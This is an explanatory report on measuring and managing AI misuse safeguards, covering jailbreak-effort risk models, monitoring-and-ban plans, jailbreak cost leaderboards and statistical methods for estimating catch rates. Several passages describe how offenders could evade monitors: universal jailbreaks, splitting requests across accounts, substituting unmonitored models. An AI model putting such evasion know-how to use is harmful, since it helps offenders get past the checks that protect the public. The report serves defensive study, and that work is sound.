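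The developer tests bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. It leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real offender would have spent replacing each account. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. For example, if a red teamer works for 40 hours and would have lost three accounts that each take 20 hours to replace, the developer counts 100 hours.

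The developer combines the curves to estimate E(r), the time an offender needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. It also needs estimates of:

- a, the number of attempts each year;
- D, the damage that a successful attempt does;
- f(t), the distribution of how long people keep trying;
- P(t), the chance of success after time t, both with no AI and with an unrestricted model;
- Q, the number of harmful requests an offender would make per day or month if the model always answered.

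The expected damage per year is then:

Risk = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time that people invest. To get the chance of success with safeguards, Clymer and colleagues shift the curve for the unrestricted model:

P_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unrestricted(r/Q)

An offender with an unrestricted model needs time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the same offender needs extra time E(r) to reach the same chance of success. The risk that the AI adds, which the paper calls uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no AI.

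The paper's equation for the risk with no AI appears to have the wrong subscript. It uses the chance of success with an unrestricted model, although the paper separately defines the chance of success without AI. As written, the equation would make the no-AI risk so high that releasing a safeguarded model would seem to reduce risk.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and each would make one request a day to an unrestricted model. Safeguards add half a day of effort per request. The provider also bans each person once every ten requests, and each ban delays them by five days, which adds another half day per request. Each person now works at half speed, so they need eight months to do what would have taken four.

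The last column follows from the others, which are assumptions apart from the totals.

| Time invested | Share of offenders | Success with no AI | Success with unrestricted AI | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 25% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 months | 10% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.035% | 1.27% | 0.35% |
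| Expected successes per year | | 0.007 | 0.254 | 0.07 |

The zero for one month with safeguards reflects Clymer and colleagues' assumption that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

These safeguards never permanently deny anyone an answer, but they remove about three quarters of the risk that an unrestricted model would add. The risk with the safeguards is still ten times the risk with no AI. If a successful attack killed 100,000 people, the safeguarded model would add an average of 6,300 deaths a year.

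Longer delays help a lot. If each request delayed the offender by three days instead of one, the safeguards would remove 97% of the added risk. At seven days, the equation puts offenders' chance of success below what it would be with no AI, because Clymer and colleagues assume that offenders keep making the same requests however long it takes. In practice, someone facing such delays would probably stop using the AI, and the risk would return to about what it was without AI.

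### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The delay can disappear if someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which offenders start projects at random times and the safeguards then stop working completely. The risk rose towards a higher level and crossed the hypothetical developer's limit three months after the failure. The developer had promised to fix such problems, or restrict access to the model, within one month.

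The risk took time to rise because most offenders still had a lot of work to do. The result depends on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model helps offenders as much as an unrestricted one would.
- How quickly an offender's chance of success grows depends only on what that chance already is and which model they are using.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start.

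The three months come from example inputs, so a real developer could have more or less time. The third assumption also looks optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak could encourage more people to try. The developer also can't respond to a jailbreak it doesn't know about, so Clymer and colleagues want it to keep red-teaming the model after release, pay people who report jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

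Safeguards can also be missing because the developer never switched them on for some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped someone who wanted a chemical or biological weapon.

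A group of paid contractors is much smaller than the public, so the risk may have been far lower than in the simulation. But the gap lasted 11 months, and the safety case depends on the safeguards staying in place.

### Can monitoring and bans be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, which came out in 2023. He expects that a small group without top experts would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, and each request would give the provider a chance to catch them.

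In his plan, the provider removes sensitive biology from its general model's training data and offers a separate biology model to customers who have proved their identity, for example with a passport. A varied set of AI monitors checks every exchange, with some seeing only part of it, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all. Experts read the most suspicious exchanges. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider permanently bans the customer and refers the case to the FBI. Before relying on the system, the provider has several red teams, including biologists, check that they would have a very high chance of getting caught if they made about 50 dangerous requests.

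Greenblatt gives an example in which experts can read only 0.1% of exchanges, and each of a skilled offender's harmful requests has a 5% chance of being among them. Over 100 requests, the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching the offender. This assumes the chances are independent, so the true figure would be much lower if the same offender kept getting past the same monitors.

Even a 99.4% chance of stopping each offender before they get all 100 answers may be too low if many people try. With 200 offenders, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets all the answers, although that person might still fail to build a weapon. Greenblatt proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with a provider's models, the provider must shut down its biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

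Greenblatt's rule can work only if the monitors catch a reasonable share of offenders. If they miss nearly everyone who uses a particular method, there will be few investigations no matter how many people use it. OpenAI took a firmer line in a June 2025 post quoted by Futurism, calling it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards are sufficient. Greenblatt's rule doesn't require an attack first, because it responds to attempts, but it lets the number of caught offenders determine how strict the safeguards should be.

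Providers would also have to decide what counts as an attempt. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Five cases would exceed Greenblatt's limit if they all led to open investigations, but such research can also have legitimate purposes.

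Greenblatt would tolerate far more misses for cybercrime. He suggests that preventing offenders from making more than 100,000 harmful requests might be enough to keep damage below $100 million, an average of $1,000 per request. By contrast, a few hundred requests could contribute to a biological catastrophe.

### Where the argument is weakest

The case for partial enforcement depends most on how many answers an offender needs. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might occasionally give advice so good that one to 30 requests would be dangerous. He doubts that so few requests would help an offender much, but says his conclusion could depend on it. If each request had a 5% chance of detection, the provider would catch 79% of people who made 30 requests but only 14% of those who made three.

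OpenAI expected that an offender would have to keep probing ChatGPT agent for weeks or months, which supports Greenblatt's assumption, but that estimate was for a 2025 system. A better model might provide in one reply what used to take ten, and an agent can carry out many steps after a single instruction. The provider has more chances to catch the offender if it monitors those steps, but it may have less time to respond.

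An offender can also divide the work among several people. Passport checks make it harder for one person to hold several accounts, but they do less against a group whose members each have a passport. If five people make 20 requests each, the provider still has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of them. But unless it can connect the accounts, the others can continue, and they may already have most of the answers. Greenblatt suggests temporarily banning close associates of anyone the provider catches.

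Rival services create a bigger problem. If an offender gets 90 of the 100 answers from a model that nobody monitors and only the other 10 from the provider, the provider's chance of catching the offender falls to 40%. Greenblatt says his plan does nothing about models whose weights anyone can download.

Slow review is easier to deal with. It matters mainly when a program sends the requests, because the program could send all 100 before a reviewer opens the first case. Greenblatt proposes pausing accounts that have many requests waiting for review.

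Pauses involve the same trade-off as bans. Pausing an account after a single flag would disrupt legitimate research, but if the provider waits for three flags, many offenders will have most of their answers by then.

### How much effort does it take to defeat safeguards?

Outside testers have started to measure the effort needed to defeat safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues' model uses as an input, but not yet in a form that the model can use directly. UK AISI, a government institute, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But safeguards against biological misuse had become much harder to defeat. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later.

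Protection varied by type of harm and by provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

A later test by the nonprofit FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated tools. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

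| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested; $24 for hacking alone |

These results are compatible with the institute's because FAR.AI tested combinations of known types of attack and assumed a low-effort attacker, while the institute's experts developed new attacks. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also notes that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

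The novice described by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, enough to cover even $14,000. The $14,000 is a minimum, so the true cost could be far higher, but the test doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford it.

The effect of partial enforcement also depends on whether it delays offenders once or on every request. In the worked example, a delay of one day per request removed about three quarters of the added risk. A single delay of one month would remove only about 44%, assuming the chance of success rises linearly between the values in the table. Seven hours of expert work on a reusable jailbreak would hardly slow down a project that takes months. A novice would need far longer, according to UK AISI. If the provider fixes the weakness within a day, the offender has to find another one, so fast repairs and bans can turn a one-time delay into a repeated one.

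Finding a jailbreak may take weeks, but if the finder publishes it, everyone else can use it immediately. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks therefore considers how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, along with how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on and how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack. Whether a jailbreak works on many tasks matters most for plans with many steps, because one that works on only a single step leaves the offender to solve the rest.

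### Which harms can a provider afford to miss?

Whether partial enforcement is enough depends most on how much damage one successful misuse can do. Enforcement that misses most offenders can still be useful when each success does limited harm, and the provider can learn from the cases it missed. But if one success could kill many people, even a 99% reduction in risk may leave too much, so the provider has to judge its safeguards by the risk that remains.

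The other properties affect how high the catch rate has to be.

| Property | A partial catch rate is more acceptable if… | It is less acceptable if… |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed | The offender needs hundreds of exchanges | A few answers are enough |
| Speed | The plan takes weeks or months | The harm can happen before anyone reviews a flag |
| Serious attempts | Few people try | Many people try |
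| Persistence | Delays make most offenders give up | Offenders will keep going for months |
| Other ways to get help | Substitutes are much worse | An unmonitored model is nearly as good |
| Recovery | Victims can recover most of what they lost | The damage is permanent |

A low catch rate is tolerable for bulk scams mainly because each scam does limited damage, even though many scammers try and they have good alternatives to the provider's AI. Most cyberattacks are similar, but one that shuts down hospitals or a power grid could kill people quickly, so a provider can't rely on reviewing the account the next day.

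Biological weapons could do the most damage, but building one may require many answers from an AI model and months of work. A monitor that misses some harmful requests can therefore be acceptable if the whole system stops nearly everyone before they finish. Clymer and colleagues warn that their estimates are highly uncertain, and that this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests or happen quickly.

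Where substitutes soon catch up, safeguards mainly give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Software companies can use it to fix security flaws, and governments can use it to prepare for outbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' model, a measure that halves the damage from each attack reduces expected harm as much as one that halves the chance that an attack succeeds.

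## How could a provider estimate its own catch rate?

To estimate how much misuse it misses, a provider can have people review a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. This works well for common violations. But if only one unflagged conversation in a million is misuse, reviewers would have to read about 96 million conversations to get a usable estimate.

For rarer misuse, a provider can sample suspicious conversations more heavily, compare what two detectors find, or send test violations through its own system. It can also check whether it had already caught offenders that police or other companies identified. These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use several and see whether the results agree.

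### How many conversations would reviewers have to read?

Let p be the share of unflagged conversations that are really misuse. Then:

Catch rate = caught / (caught + p × number of unflagged conversations)

If reviewers label n random conversations, the standard error of their estimate of p is √[p(1 − p)/n]. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. To keep it within 20% of p, the provider needs:

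1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] = 0.2p

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 96(1 − p)/p

The review times below assume five minutes per conversation.

| Misuse among unflagged conversations | Labels needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 800 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 8,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 80,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 96 million | 8 million hours |

Each of these samples contains about 96 cases of misuse. The rarer misuse is, the more innocent conversations reviewers have to read to find that many. Halving the error to 10% would take four times as many labels.

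A 20% error in the number of misses usually means a smaller error in the catch rate. Suppose a provider estimates that 8,000 to 12,000 of its unflagged conversations are misuse. If it caught 2,000 cases, its catch rate is between 14% and 20%. If it caught 40,000, the rate is between 77% and 83%.

A much smaller sample can put an upper limit on the share of conversations that contain a miss. If reviewers find no misses in n random conversations, the true share is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used this rule for Ash, an AI mental health app. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations, whether or not the app's classifier had flagged them, to put an upper limit on how often the app could be failing people at risk of suicide or self-harm. For a sample of 600 with no misses, the limit is 0.5% of all conversations, which would still allow 50,000 misses on a service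 with 10 million conversations.

### Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which needs fewer labels:

1. A classifier scores everything the platform left up, and the platform sorts it into groups by score.
2. Reviewers label a small pilot sample from each group, such as 50 items.
3. They then label more items from the groups that are large or that contain a mix of violations and innocent items. If a group is almost all innocent or almost all violations, a few labels are enough to estimate its share.
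4. The platform multiplies each group's share of violations by the group's size and adds up the results.

People still decide what counts as a violation, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

In this invented example, a provider has 10 million unflagged conversations, and 1 in 1,000 is misuse.

| Classifier's score | Conversations | Misuse (assumed) | Labels needed (derived) |
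|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100,000 | 8,000 | 2,900 |
| Next 9% | 900,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| Bottom 90% | 9 million | 200 | 4,500 |
| Total | 10 million | 10,000 | 11,600 |

The provider needs 11,600 labels instead of 96,000, but only because the classifier gives nearly all the misuse a high score. Reviewers will probably find no misuse among the 4,500 conversations from the bottom group, but under the 3/n rule that group could still contain up to 6,000 misses. Offenders who know how to look innocent are likely to be in that group.

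Wei and colleagues found smaller savings. Stratified sampling cut the number of labels needed by up to half for the news comments they had used to test a keyword filter, and by 15% to 42% for six Reddit forums.

Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks Reddit moderators removed in December 2022. The estimates ranged from 9.9% on a politics forum to 83.6% on a legal advice forum. These are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see why moderators had removed a comment and counted every removal as a personal attack. The legal advice forum also removes many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of its removals were attacks, its rate would be about a third. A provider therefore has to check a sample of its bans as well as a sample of what it missed.

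### How Pinterest does it every day

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

Pinterest's safety models give each item a risk score. The system multiplies this score by the item's views and uses the result to set the item's chance of being sampled. A language model then labels the sampled items according to a written policy. To correct for the uneven sampling, the system divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. If two items have the same number of views but one was 20 times as likely to be sampled, the likelier one counts for a twentieth as much as the other.

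An AI provider could do the same with conversations. Suppose it samples one in ten of the 100,000 most suspicious conversations and one in 1,000 of the other 9.9 million. It finds 500 cases of misuse among the suspicious ones and two among the rest. It would then estimate a total of 500 × 10 + 2 × 1,000 = 7,000 cases. A third case among the rest would raise the estimate to 8,000.

Pinterest's samples, weighted by both views and a risk score, contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. But giving the risk score too much weight can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power so that risky items dominated the sample. A fifth of the sampled items then broke the rules, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection had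 a very large effect on the estimate.

Anthropic has done part of this work. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic had a Claude model score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with its classifiers' flags. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The 31% isn't a catch rate, because some of those conversations may have been harmless and other safeguards may have stopped some of the rest. Anthropic also notes that Clio, the tool it used, can't find rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

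### When the labels are wrong

Model-made labels are cheap. Pinterest puts the saving at about 95% compared with human review. But even a very accurate labeller can make rare misuse look far more common than it is. If the labeller recognises a share r of real misuse and wrongly labels a share f of innocent conversations, then:

Measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The table assumes that r is 90% and f is 0.1%.

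| True share of misuse | Measured share | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | about 1,000 |

In the last row, almost everything the labeller flags as misuse is a mistake. A provider that believed the result would overestimate the misuse it was missing by a factor of about 1,000.

If the provider knows r and f, it can solve the equation for p:

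p = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with r and f estimated from human-labelled examples. But when misuse is rare, a small error in f can make the corrected share much too high or too low. If the measured share is 0.19%, the corrected share is 0.1% when f is 0.1%, but only 0.04% when f is 0.15%. To measure an f of 0.1% to within 20%, people would have to check about 96,000 innocent conversations, as many as they would have to check in a random sample if the provider didn't use the model.

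People have much less work if they check only the conversations that the model labels as misuse. In a sample of 100,000, where 100 cases are real, the model would find 90 of them and wrongly label about 100 innocent conversations. People would read about 190 conversations and remove the mistakes. Dividing the remaining 90 by r, which is 0.9 here, gives the correct total of 100.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a similar division of labour to count mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. A keyword search flagged a fraction of a percent of the reports, and people checked a model's answers about those. The model also searched a large random sample of the rest for cases the keywords had missed. The study corrected for the model's errors only among the flagged reports, because mentions of pregnancy were too rare in the whole collection for a stable correction.

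Checking positive labels doesn't reveal misuse that the labeller fails to recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the types of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. In one test the judge reported no defects, and the true number can't be calculated from a count of zero.

The provider also has to measure r and f on the kind of traffic it is sampling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested an AI judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The quantity r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Reusing error rates from one model could make the weaker of two models look better, with high apparent confidence. Similarly, a labeller's results on last year's blunt requests are a poor guide to how well it recognises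 this year's disguised ones.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture–recapture, and a provider can do something similar with two detectors.

Suppose detector A finds 400 offending accounts, detector B finds 200, and 80 accounts are on both lists. A found 80 of B's 200 accounts, or 40%. If A also finds 40% of all offending accounts, there must be 1,000:

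Estimated total = (A's accounts × B's accounts) / accounts on both lists = 400 × 200 / 80 = 1,000

Together, the detectors found 520 accounts, or 52% of the estimated total. The provider doesn't need to read any unflagged conversations to calculate this.

The calculation assumes that B's accounts are as hard for A to find as any others, which is rarely true. Suppose the 1,000 accounts belong to careless offenders, and another 4,000 belong to careful ones whom neither detector finds. The two lists would not change, but A's true catch rate would be 8% instead of 40%.

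Other fields have the same problem. In 1998, researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines, and noted that their result was a lower bound. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being harder to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as high, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026). In disease surveillance, doctors and laboratories are both more likely to record severe cases, which makes official records look more complete than they are, as *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains.

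The provider will instead overestimate the total if the two detectors tend to catch different accounts. For example, if A works best in English and B in Russian, few accounts will be on both lists. The same happens if the provider bans the accounts A flags before B can examine them. It can avoid this second problem by running both detectors on the same saved conversations.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. A third detector could likewise show a provider that A and B tend to catch the same offenders, but it couldn't reveal offenders whom all three miss.

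The result also depends on what the provider counts. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two lists of phishing sites. The lists captured about 40% of scams but 80% of the blocks of internet addresses involved.

### Planted tests

A planted test covers the whole process, from first message to ban, and the provider knows exactly how many violations it sent. The main statistical limit is the number of tests.

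Suppose a provider opens 60 test accounts and catches them all. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is 5% when m is about 4.9%. The provider therefore can't rule out missing about one account in 20. To show that it misses less than 1%, it would need to catch every one of about 300 test accounts. If it caught 45 of the 60, its estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 84%.

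These calculations treat the tests as independent. If the 60 accounts use only six methods, with ten accounts each, the provider has effectively run six independent tests. Even if it catches all six, it could still be missing up to 39% of the methods that offenders use.

Testers may also behave differently from offenders, as the red teamers in OpenAI's two-day trial probably did. An employee who opens a new account and asks for malware is easier to catch than a thief who uses an established customer's stolen key. If the provider copies its tests from offenders it has already banned, the estimated catch rate will probably be too high. If experts spend weeks looking for weaknesses, the estimate may be too low for ordinary scammers.

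Planted tests are better at showing whether a safeguard is working at all. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for 11 months. A weekly test on each platform would probably have exposed the gap within weeks.

A provider can make its tests more realistic by buying accounts from the sellers who supply offenders. The researchers who bought fake Twitter accounts found that Twitter had caught only 8% of the ones they left unused. An AI provider that bought accounts this way would still have to imitate how offenders use them.

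Planted information can also help count offenders instead of their accounts. Moore and Clayton, in *Discovering Phishing Dropboxes Using Email Metadata*, entered made-up email addresses into 170 fake PayPal pages. They searched an email company's records for those addresses and found 17 mailboxes where criminals were collecting stolen passwords. From these and similar mailboxes, they estimated that at most 120 to 160 criminals were behind that month's PayPal attacks, which used 13,018 hostnames. An AI provider could plant decoy API keys where thieves look for real ones and see how many groups try to use them.

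### Offenders whom someone else found

Police cases, victims' reports and tips from other companies can identify offenders independently of the provider's own detectors. The provider can then check whether it had acted against each offender before receiving the outside report. If it had already caught 8 of 50, its catch rate among them is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 29%.

These samples can be biased in either direction. If the police mostly catch careless criminals, the provider will have caught an unusually large share of them too, so its estimate will be too high. Victim reports can make the estimate too low, because victims only report crimes that happened. Suppose the provider bans 60 of 100 fraudsters before they steal anything, and victims later report ten of the other 40. The provider had caught none of those ten, so its estimate would be 0%, although its actual catch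 rate is 60%.

The best outside sample would include offenders whether or not they succeeded. For example, if police seize a criminal group's records, they may find a list of every AI account the group opened. Without such a list, outside cases can show how offenders got past the safeguards, but they don't put a reliable limit on how many did.

A better classifier can also reveal misuse that a provider missed earlier. Suppose a provider caught 600 offending accounts in a month, then ran a new classifier on the saved conversations and confirmed 400 more. Its original catch rate was at most 60%, and probably lower, because the new classifier also misses some misuse.

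The provider can only rescan conversations it has kept, which leaves out most traffic from customers with zero data retention.

### Which method suits which misuse?

| Method | Cost | Usual error in the catch rate | Effect on privacy | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Very high for rare misuse | Too high if reviewers can't recognise the misuse | People read many innocent conversations | Harassment and other common violations |
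| Weighted sample with model labels | Moderate | Too low if innocent conversations get labelled as misuse; too high if the model misses disguised misuse | Software reads many conversations; people read few | Bulk scams, influence operations |
| Two detectors | Low | Too high if both favour easy cases | Little extra reading | Influence operations, hacking |
| Planted tests | Low for scams, high for biology | Too high if testers are easier to catch than offenders | None | Biological weapons questions, checking that safeguards are on |
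| Outside cases | Low, but slow | Too low if they include only successful crimes | People read suspects' conversations | Fraud, hacking |
| Rescanning | Low | Too high, because the new classifier also misses misuse | Requires stored conversations | Newly discovered methods |

Privacy is a serious obstacle to random sampling. To estimate misuse that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations, strangers would have to read the private conversations of about 96,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, if the sample included one conversation per user. If a model labeled the sample and people checked only the conversations it flagged, they would read about 200. The provider could also remove names before anyone reads a conversation, but this may hide evidence that several accounts belong to one person.

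For most kinds of misuse, a provider could combine the methods like this:

1. Choose a type of misuse, a unit and a period, and define what counts as acting on a case.
2. Review a random sample of the cases it acted on, to find out how many were real.
3. Sample everything else, including cases that reviewers looked at and cleared. Give suspicious cases a higher chance of selection, have a model label them, and have people check each positive label.
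4. Run outside cases and planted tests through the same labelling process to estimate how much misuse it recognises.
5. Compare the result with the catch rate among outside cases and with the overlap between detectors.
6. Repeat the estimate with the same definitions, and rescan old conversations when a better classifier arrives.

Suppose a provider closes 5,000 accounts for fraud in three months, and a review of 500 finds that 90% were closed correctly, which implies 4,500 real cases. Based on the sample, the provider estimates that it missed 6,000 more. But its labelling process recognised only 75% of known fraud accounts, so it raises that estimate to 8,000 (6,000 / 0.75). Its catch rate is then 4,500 / 12,500, or 36%. If the number of misses could be 20% higher or lower, the catch rate is between 32% and 41%.

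The provider then finds that it caught only 8 of 50 fraudsters reported by outsiders, or 16%. Even the top of the range for that figure, 29%, is below the earlier estimate of 32%. The labelling process may be missing more fraud than the provider assumed, or the outside cases may include too many successful scams. The provider should investigate the difference and publish both figures rather than average them, because the average wouldn't measure anything.

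This procedure won't work for cases like someone asking three careful questions about a pathogen. Such cases are too rare to sample, and even an expert may not recognise them. The provider would have to rely on tests planted by biologists, and could claim a catch rate only for the methods those biologists tried.

### What should a provider publish?

OpenAI has published estimates for another kind of rare conversation. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These users are in distress and aren't offenders, but measuring how common such conversations are is similar to measuring misuse. OpenAI published the figures with a warning that small differences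 in method can change them significantly.

For misuse, the most useful disclosure would include:

- the unit and the definition of the misuse;
- the number of cases caught and the estimated number missed, with a confidence interval;
- how the provider looked for the misses, and which customers it left out;
- the typical time from the first harmful message to the ban.

For example, a provider could report that it closed an estimated 32–41% of the accounts used for fraud on its consumer chatbot last quarter, and that it closed half of those within four days of the first fraudulent message. The four-day figure would cover only the accounts the provider found.

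The main argument for secrecy, that such figures could help attackers, is a weak reason to withhold an overall rate for fraud, since a scammer can learn more by opening a few cheap accounts and seeing how long they last. Separate rates for each language, technique or cloud service would be more dangerous, because they would show offenders where they are least likely to be caught. The provider could give those details to a regulator or an outside auditor and publish only the overall rate, a few months later.

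Keeping the catch rate secret makes more sense for biological weapons, where an offender may not want to risk testing the safeguards. Publishing a catch rate of 30% could lead someone to try. Pinterest keeps absolute figures for its sensitive policies confidential and publishes only relative ones, which help in checking its method but don't show how much it misses.

Providers also have a commercial reason not to publish their catch rates. A company that reports catching 36% of fraud will look worse than a rival that reports only millions of bans. Once companies compete on catch rates, they can raise their own by narrowing their rules or searching less thoroughly for misses. Publishing the number of misses and the search method would make this easier to spot.

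### What the law required by late 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a catch rate, since platforms now have to report recall. But Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which content to test, so a company could use everything visible on the platform or only the content that users reported.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A measured catch rate would be good evidence that their safeguards work, but the Act doesn't require them to publish one.

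No US federal law requires AI providers to disclose what share of misuse they miss. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to estimate how much misuse goes undetected.

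To get comparable figures, regulators would have to define the unit and the types of misuse, and require companies to include unflagged traffic in the sample.
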